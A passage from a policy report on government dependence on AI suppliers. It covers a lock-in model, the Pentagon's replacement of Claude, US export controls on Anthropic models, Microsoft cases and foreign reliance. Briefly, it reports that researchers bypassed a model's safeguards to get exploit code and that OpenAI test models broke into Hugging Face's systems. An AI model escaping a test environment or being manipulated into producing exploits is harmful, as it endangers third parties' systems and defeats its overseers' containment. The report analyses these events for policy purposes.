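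Suppose the benefits office discovers that its model often misreads letters from one hospital. The supplier would have good reason to fix the problem quickly if the office could move to a rival within a month, but if moving would take two years, the supplier can promise a fix in some future version. The office has less reason to look for the next fault, so it monitors less and finds less evidence. As a result, the supplier faces fewer penalties and spends less on mitigation, and the system does more harm.

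The supplier opens its system to inspection only as far as the purchasing rules require. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", meaning that the supplier meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. An agency could have complete documentation for a system that keeps making the same mistakes.

Their worked example sets θ at 0.6 and the required auditability at 0.2, and gives the other costs and sensitivities a value of 1. Two equations then determine the outcome:

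m = (0.6 − e) × 1/(1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

e = λF × [1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ]

The term exp(−0.2 − m) is the probability that no usable evidence of harm turns up, which falls as the agency monitors more. In the first equation, the agency monitors until a little more monitoring would cost as much as the agency expects to recover from it. It therefore monitors less when s is high or when little harm remains. In the second, the supplier mitigates until a little more mitigation would cost as much as it would save in penalties.

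Solving the equations gives the first three rows of this table. The last two rows are this report's own calculation.

| Situation | s | Δ | λF | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in, weaker penalties | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
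| Easier switching, weaker penalties | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Making it easier to switch reduces the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. Adding independent audits reduces it to zero, and the agency stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. Audits alone would be enough in this example. Once Δ reaches about 0.42, the supplier prevents all the harm even if s is still 9, because the auditors don't depend on the agency's ability to leave.

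Real audits won't reduce harm to zero. The example reaches zero partly because it assumes that full prevention is possible and worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become proxy compliance if the auditors lack independence or access. They suggest measures that don't rely on the agency's monitoring, such as requiring suppliers to report serious incidents to the regulator, or making them liable for harm even if no one finds a fault in advance.

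### If dependence also weakens the regulator

In the model, the regulator's penalties stay the same however dependent the agency becomes. This makes sense for a private hospital that buys AI, because the regulator does not need the hospital's software. But a government agency and the regulator may answer to the same ministers, and Dickens's argument suggests that ministers who rely on AI would be reluctant to punish its makers.

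If dependence halved the penalties, λF would fall from 1 to 0.5. With s still at 9, mitigation would fall from 0.23 to about 0.12, and expected harm would rise from 0.37 to about 0.48. The agency would monitor slightly more, because there would be more harm to find, but not enough to make up for the weaker penalties.

Easier switching would then reduce expected harm only to 0.41, which is higher than under high lock-in with full penalties. Independent audits would also have to be much stronger to prevent all harm, with a Δ of about 1.02 instead of 0.42, because audit evidence has less effect if the regulator does little with it. So a government that makes its suppliers easy to replace may still see more harm if its reliance on AI in general makes the regulator timid.

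The halving is an assumption, and I know of no evidence on how much dependence reduces penalties. Burnat and Davidson did not fit their numbers to data either, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size. Their model also covers only one supplier at one point in time, which leaves out competition between suppliers and the damage a scandal would do to a company's reputation.

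### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon had to replace Claude, an Anthropic model that it was using in a war. The US government had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. According to Harris and Cho, defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and carry out cyber operations.

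The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic insisted on two limits. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. It also ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

The Pentagon objected that both categories contain many grey areas and that it couldn't argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). It wanted its own rules to govern any tool it had bought. The Pentagon was worried about a real form of supplier dependency, whoever ought to set such limits, because a supplier that can refuse a use can stop a task. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what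 the Pentagon had called its "best and final offer".

The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. But in the same announcement, quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, he said Anthropic would continue to provide its services to the department. A day later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

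Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon said it had informed Anthropic and that the designation was "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported. But the military kept using Claude for months.

### Seven months to replace Claude

Within days of the announcement, an investor in defence technology firms said some of his companies were already replacing Claude, Capital Brief reported. These smaller users probably had fewer systems to change than the Pentagon, and they had large defence contracts to lose.

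The Pentagon started more slowly. On 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department would need more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 1 May, the department had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

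The six-month deadline passed in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the department confirmed that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The phase-out took just over seven months and finished more than a month late.

Accounts differ on when the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs, stopped using Claude. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and fed the results into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

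Former officials and contractors gave the BBC a different impression, saying the department was still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran a week before the October announcement (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). They describe Maven as one of the main places where officials used Claude, but the report gives no date for Claude's removal from that system. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir moved most Maven users to another model while some teams kept Claude. Michael had an obvious reason to make the change sound smooth, but he was in a position to know, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous.

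Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Maven fits the worst case described above, because the Pentagon had to replace a model inside another company's product, and had to do it during a war, when a failed change could have led to deaths.

Even after the October statement, some people at the Pentagon may still use Claude. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said the department did not use it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. That leaves room for other uses, such as finding weaknesses in the department's own software. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that in May Michael had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair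 such weaknesses.

### Two courts reach different conclusions

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order to federal agencies. GSA, which had removed Anthropic from its main purchasing list, put it back.

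On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She permanently blocked the designation and Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing business with the company, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In her view, the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company. She also found no evidence of a bad motive on the supplier's part, which the law in that case required.

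On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority interpreted the law behind this designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as covering a supplier that might disrupt the government's work without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

The majority's reasons matter for any government that relies on a model with usage limits. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also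 concluded that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical. The law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm worries that this reasoning could apply to many suppliers, such as a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills.

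Anthropic pointed out that the government continued to use Claude after calling it an urgent risk. The court was not persuaded, partly because it considered this use limited. A government can sincerely fear a supplier and still need months to replace it, so continued use doesn't prove that the risk was invented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth had announced the decision before finding reasons for it. They also warned that AI companies would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

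On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no news of a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, as MeriTalk explains, while the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider restrictions.

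Civilian agencies were adopting Claude while another part of the government was removing it. Anthropic says that civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, though the company had a reason to choose a flattering figure and the growth may have started from a low base. One department's decision to leave a supplier may therefore do little to reduce the government's overall dependence on it.

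### Why the Pentagon was able to leave

The Pentagon was locked in by the definition used earlier, because it wanted to leave Anthropic on 27 February but switching costs kept it there for months. The technical work may have needed less than seven months, since officials had been given half a year and had little reason to finish early. Another agency might need longer, because few have the Pentagon's budget or a president demanding the change.

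The Pentagon also relied on Anthropic's cooperation. If the company had cut off service on the day of the announcement, the military would have lost Claude the day before the war began. Amodei had refused a contract term but had not threatened to withdraw immediately. A bankrupt supplier, or one under orders from a hostile foreign government, might cut off service without notice.

Michael called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He must have meant mainly the classified systems, because GenAI.mil had offered Gemini since December. He proposed using several models because the best one changes so often. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, and no published test compares the models on this work. Still, his remarks at least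 suggest that the replacements were usable.

This should make the next change of supplier easier, especially if the Pentagon keeps several models approved and connected. It could also give the department more bargaining power over prices and repairs, as one would expect from Burnat and Davidson's account of recourse. But the Pentagon used its power to escape limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that can easily replace its suppliers can demand a safer product, but it can also choose the company that sets the fewest limits on use.

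The Pentagon also never had to work without AI. It moved intelligence analysis from Claude to models that do much the same work, and by September several companies were competing to supply them. This made the Pentagon less dependent on any one supplier, but it still relied on AI as much as before.

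## Whether dependence has held back US restrictions on AI

If Dickens is right, this continuing reliance on AI should make American officials less willing to restrict it. The US is a good place to look for this effect because its government uses AI widely and has legal power over most of the leading AI companies.

### Signs of reduced willingness

We would expect agencies that rely on AI to argue against rules that would interrupt their work. The clearest evidence would be a memo in which an agency asks the White House to change a draft rule because it can't do without the model. But not finding one is only weak evidence that dependence has had no effect, because governments rarely publish such memos and an official may cite national security rather than admit that her office can no longer work without AI.

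A government might also exempt its own uses from a rule that binds everyone else. Exemptions are easier to find, but agencies get them for reasons other than dependence. For example, a spy agency may need one because the rule would make it publish secrets. An exemption is better evidence of dependence if the agency wanted it to keep a tool it already used.

If dependence holds back restrictions, we would also expect officials to go easier on a supplier they depend on than on another company with a similar failure. Suppose hackers steal a million people's records from each of two companies. The government uses the first for its email and buys nothing from the second. If it fines the second $50 million and only sends the first a warning letter, reliance is a plausible explanation. Real failures are rarely this similar, so the comparison usually involves some guesswork.

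None of this would reveal a rule that nobody proposed because everyone expected the agencies to object.

### Microsoft and the US government

Vaintrob suggests that Microsoft may already have special advantages because the government depends on it. In 2021, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the country's cyber defences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company offered agencies better security products free for a limited time. Its consultants then installed them. The news organisation ProPublica investigated the offer and concluded that Microsoft meant to earn billions in new revenue and keep competitors out.

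Once the free period ended, agencies had to pay to keep the products. ProPublica reported that they were effectively locked in, because leaving would have meant installing a rival's software and retraining staff. Microsoft's salespeople also recommended that agencies save money by dropping competitors' products, according to InformationWeek's *Does the US Government Have a Cybersecurity Monoculture Problem?* An agency that did so would have had fewer alternatives when it had to start paying Microsoft.

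In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service. They reached the inboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (IT Brew, 2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major hacks, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack in April 2024. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusion that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. According to CIO Dive, it urged Microsoft to publish a plan for fundamental reforms. This was a mild remedy, but the Board was advisory and could not fine anyone.

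It is unclear whether Microsoft paid any federal penalty or lost any federal contract over the breach. NetChoice (2025), an industry lobby group that wants the government to buy from more suppliers, claims that the Biden administration gave Microsoft more money after the hacks. Its source is a Breitbart article, so the claim needs better support.

A decision later in 2024 is more informative. FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, was reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. Microsoft had not supplied proper security documentation, and the reviewers said they were not confident they could judge how secure the service was. They approved it anyway, with what ProPublica called a "buyer beware" notice to agencies (quoted in Schneier 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*).

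The Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* quotes one of the reasons given in the approval document, that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" the service. The Justice Department had adopted it early, which helped it spread before FedRAMP had finished checking it. This is unusually direct evidence because a government body itself recorded existing use as a reason for leniency.

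Reliance may not have been the only influence on the approval. FedRAMP partly depends on outside firms to check products, and ProPublica points out that the company under review hires and pays those firms. Microsoft later offered a job to an official who had played a role in the approval process, though it denies any connection. The reviewers also weren't necessarily wrong to consider the disruption, since agencies might have created new security problems if they had moved sensitive files in a hurry. But agencies would have faced much less disruption if FedRAMP had decided before they adopted the service.

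The prospect of government business may also have made Microsoft less careful. According to a summary on the Online Journalism Awards page, earlier ProPublica reporting found that the company ignored internal warnings about a flaw for years because it feared losing government contracts if it addressed the problem. Russian hackers later exploited the flaw. A supplier that wants to look secure to a large customer can be reluctant to admit problems.

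### Where the comparison with AI fails

ProPublica has compared the free Microsoft upgrades with the near-free AI deals of 2025. The sales method is similar, and Microsoft now uses it for AI. It offered its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months to millions of government users who already had one of its larger software packages, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft, GSA Strike OneGov Deal With Free Copilot Year*.

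But FedRAMP was deciding what agencies could buy, while Dickens worries about laws on what companies may build or sell to anyone. A government could be lenient about what it buys and still regulate companies strictly, especially if different people do the two jobs.

AI models also seem easier to replace than office software, which holds years of an agency's emails and files. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in its classified systems, and other companies had usable models ready. One official said the department had recently started using a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

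The dangers also differ, in ways that could make agencies either more or less lenient about AI. Insecure email exposes the government's own secrets, yet officials were lenient with Microsoft despite this strong reason to be strict. The victims of a dangerous AI model might mostly be other people, which could make agencies even more lenient. But officials may also see a model that is very good at hacking as a weapon that foreign spies could use. That fear, which they didn't have about Outlook, led them to restrict a model that the government was using in June 2026.

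### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the US.

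Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

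Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to every company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was even roughly right, the order was very strict.

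The government also stretched its legal powers to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. If the government had wanted an excuse to leave AI alone, it could easily have used its own guidance.

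The order affected agencies that used the models. Some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official reportedly said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost access. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions.

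Other agencies had been trying to get access. Two days before the order, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies as eager for the new tools but lacking instructions for them. The administration had also been discussing full access for its main civilian cyberdefence agency.

The Pentagon nevertheless supported the order in public. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles", as Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026) reports. This suggests that the Pentagon was not lobbying against the order to protect its own tools. But Davies was praising a decision by her own president, and the NSA would probably have kept any objections private.

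The order is strong evidence against the idea that a government is unwilling to restrict AI that it uses. It is weaker evidence that the government knew what it would lose by doing so. The order's text applied only to foreigners, so Lutnick may have expected American agencies to keep the model. They lost it as a side effect of Anthropic's decision to switch it off for everyone. The government's actions after it learned that the NSA had lost access are a better test of its willingness.

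### Did the government's own needs hasten the reversal?

Officials kept the full restrictions in place for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

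American agencies therefore got the model back before foreign governments and the public, as one would expect if the government's own needs mattered. But the administration was worried about foreign spies, so American institutions were also the least risky place to start. Most of the argument for the reversal also applied to private companies that defend power grids or banks. If the NSA's needs had been decisive, Lutnick could have made an exception for the agency within days.

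Lutnick said appropriate safeguards were in place and cited "significant progress" in his talks with Anthropic. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote that the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The Philadelphia Inquirer says this reversal came "without public explanation". That is a little unfair, though Lutnick never said exactly what had made the model safe enough.

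Anthropic says it trained an extra filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter can only partly explain why the government changed its mind.

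Several other pressures could have had the same effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, and the order's unusual legal basis gave the government a reason to settle the matter before a judge ruled. President Trump also said on 19 June that he didn't see Anthropic as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

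The government's needs probably helped end the order sooner, but the public record doesn't show that they did. The best evidence would be messages between the NSA and the Commerce Department from those two weeks.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also promised to let government testers examine some new models before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials had more say over new models at the end of June than at the start, although much of it rested on promises rather than a statute.

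One of these promises could create a new dependency. Anthropic offered the government a large amount of computing power for tests and research, along with staff to help. This could improve the tests, but a testing body that gets its computing power from Anthropic may hesitate to recommend another order like Lutnick's.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) objects to news coverage that described the models as having gone rogue, because that description distracts from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to contain the test. In early August, Meta also said its AI had hacked another company.

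That month, the administration told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies that it would review new models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration wanted to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review doesn't cover open models, whose code users can alter. An executive at one company complained that these could be just as dangerous.

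A review before release would do little to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think regulation in general pays too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how people run it. Officials may simply have worried more about their own secrets and weapons than about a private company's servers, which would explain this gap without any reliance on AI.

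By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI companies and members of Congress had begun their own inquiries. On 29 September, the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading companies. This response looks mild for an industry whose products had just broken into other companies' systems. Investigations can lead to penalties but don't create new rules, and companies can leave a voluntary accord.

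Agencies' reliance on AI could have helped hold back restrictions. The Pentagon was moving classified work to OpenAI and Google models in the same months, so a law suspending such models would have been very inconvenient for it. The FTC uses far less AI than the Pentagon, but its leaders can no longer count on independence from the president, because *Trump v. Slaughter* let him dismiss them.

In June, an export order made Anthropic withdraw its best models over a possible misuse that had harmed nobody. When OpenAI's models later broke into another company, the government did not respond with a similar export order. By then, the Pentagon was trying to do without Anthropic and needed OpenAI more. This contrast also suggests that officials may go easier on suppliers they rely on.

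But the two failures were quite different. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, so foreign spies could have tried Amazon's method themselves, while OpenAI could stop its own test. The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and might have treated it more harshly even if no agency had used ChatGPT.

The administration also preferred voluntary measures before the break-ins. In May, Trump dropped a draft order that would have forced companies to submit models for a government safety review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run the administration's AI policy, was among those who persuaded him that the 90-day requirement was too strict and would help Chinese competitors. The order Trump issued on 2 June instead called for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The September accord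 continued this approach, so it may have had little to do with anything agencies feared losing that summer.

### China, lobbying, ideology and money

Competition with China is the reason officials give most often. They believe the US leads China by about six months and worry that strict rules would waste that lead. This could explain why Trump dropped the compulsory review. But fear of China was also a stated reason for the June order, so the explanation is hard to test because the same fear can make the government either stricter or more lenient.

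It also fits badly with the administration's policy on chips. In April 2025, the government stopped Nvidia from selling one of its last permitted AI chips to China. In July, after meeting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump reversed this on condition that the government received a share of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the New York Times that the export control policy was "incoherent".

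Lobbying explains the chip decision better than dependence does. It also helps explain the failure of the compulsory review, which Sacks opposed, and perhaps the end of the June order, which the cybersecurity industry opposed. But companies can lobby for restrictions too. The warning that led to the June order came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic in AI but also sells access to Anthropic's models.

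The government's share of Nvidia's revenue is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the government profited directly from relaxing a restriction. But it would have had this financial interest in selling AI chips even if no official had ever used a chatbot. The wider economy gives politicians a similar interest. Investment in AI has become large enough that a president might avoid strict rules just to keep a boom going.

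The timing suggests that ideology explains the administration's hands-off approach better than dependence does. The administration took that approach throughout its first year, mostly before GenAI.mil spread chatbots through the Pentagon. As reliance grew, the government imposed its strictest controls yet in June 2026 and announced its review of new models in August. If reliance were the main influence on policy, restrictions should have weakened over that period.

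Dependence could still have had a smaller effect. AI models became much better at hacking in the same period, and Mythos frightened officials who had opposed regulation. They might have been even stricter if their own agencies had not wanted the model. But on the evidence so far, ideology and lobbying seem to have held back American restrictions more than dependence did.

### Comparisons that could separate these explanations

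The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic's Claude and Mythos comes closest to a useful comparison, because the company and the politics are the same for both. The department banned Claude from work such as intelligence analysis, where other companies' models could replace it. But it made an exception for Mythos, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The NSA was using Mythos by April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), while government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

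Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. One former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The department banned Claude but kept Mythos, apparently because it could replace only Claude. Ideology and lobbying don't easily explain why it would treat two Anthropic models differently.

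The Air Force also became less strict with its contractors. In mid-July, it told them to remove Anthropic's products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month, it told them they didn't have to do so yet. The New York Times saw this as a sign that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could not punish Anthropic without weakening the military. But the Air Force also said in the second message that the guidance might change with the court cases, so legal caution alone may explain the delay.

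These examples show that governments can soften restrictions on AI they need, but the ban on Anthropic was a response to a contract dispute, not a rule to protect the public. Officials might give up a useful tool more readily if they believed it was dangerous. They might also restrict other people's use while keeping their own. According to Claw Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations an earlier version of Mythos, partly because they feared slower service for the government. Anthropic disputed this concern and later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations. If the report is right, relying on AI made the government more willing to restrict it, though for selfish reasons.

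Comparing departments can be a misleading way to judge whether dependence on an AI company makes them friendlier to it. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick suggested Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, insisted that the company was still a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had relied on Claude more than most departments, but by then it had almost finished replacing it, and its leaders had a quarrel with Anthropic that Lutnick did not share.

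A better study would ask many agencies about the same proposed rule. Suppose Congress considers a bill that would let officials suspend any frontier model for 90 days. Researchers could measure each agency's reliance by how much of its work it could still do during a suspension, and compare this with the changes it requested to the bill. If agencies that could do only 40% of their work wanted exemptions and agencies that could do 95% did not, reliance would be a good explanation for the requests. The researchers would have to compare agencies with similar jobs, because a military agency may want exemptions from most rules regardless of the technology it uses.

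A change of president would help to separate the effect of reliance on AI from that of ideology, since the new president's agencies would still depend on the same systems. Dickens's argument would look much stronger if a president who had campaigned for strict AI rules weakened them once in office, on the advice of agencies that used AI.

Comparing countries could show whether weak AI rules result from government reliance on AI or from lobbying and economic growth. If lobbying or growth is the main cause, a country with many AI companies and little government use should have weak rules. If reliance is the main cause, rules should be weak even in a country that has no large AI companies but whose agencies depend heavily on AI. Officials there would have little domestic industry to protect, though they would have to worry about whether a foreign company or its government might cut off their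 access.

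## Governments that depend on foreign AI companies

Most governments depend on foreign AI companies because nearly all the leading ones are American or Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. A British or Brazilian agency that uses a frontier model therefore depends on both the company that supplies it and the government that can give that company orders.

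### When the supplier's government can end the service

A supplier may choose to cut off a government. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian about an Israeli military unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". An agency can prepare for this by keeping a second supplier ready.

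It is harder to prepare for an order like the one that made Anthropic switch off its best models in June 2026. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, ordinary continuity plans assume that a supplier has gone bankrupt or has a technical fault. In June, Anthropic was working normally but couldn't legally provide the service, so its engineers had nothing to repair and most customers had no claim under their contracts. Customers who used the models through different cloud companies lost access at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. The US government published no criteria for the restriction and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

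Suppose a Danish benefits office has contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the US restricts one company's model, the office can switch to another, but it loses access to all of them if the US blocks the three companies from serving Denmark during a trade dispute. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, while the June order took effect within days.

Other governments can cause similar interruptions. In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. EU rules forbid giving resources to a sanctioned company, and services can count as resources, so Microsoft probably suspended them as a precaution. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft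 restored the services just before a hearing. China could also restrict foreign access to its companies' models.

Christakis notes that such suspensions have been rare and narrow. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and American AI companies have a reason to lobby against broad restrictions because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The two are probably right to want agencies to plan for suspensions, though an office that would lose only a drafting assistant for three weeks needs little planning.

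### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has had to plan for much worse. Its case mostly concerns office software rather than AI, but it shows how American sanctions can hurt a public body that relies on American suppliers.

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

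Smith told reporters that nothing Microsoft had done amounted to ending its services to the court, Justice Info reports. He also said that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. His denial concerns service to the court and doesn't settle who disconnected the prosecutor, which was still in dispute when heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* appeared. Microsoft may well have kept serving the court while either the company or the court closed Khan's account. Either way, the prosecutor had to find another email provider.

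The court had gradually become dependent on American suppliers. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* quotes Herman von Hebel, who became the court's chief administrator in 2013, as saying that suppliers' nationality was not yet being discussed. In 2022, the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores evidence and helps staff analyse it. The prosecutor's office later opened an online portal that uses AI to help sort reports of crimes. After the sanctions, staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw.

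On 31 October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. It replaces Word and Outlook but not the systems that hold the evidence, and the court was still working with Microsoft months later.

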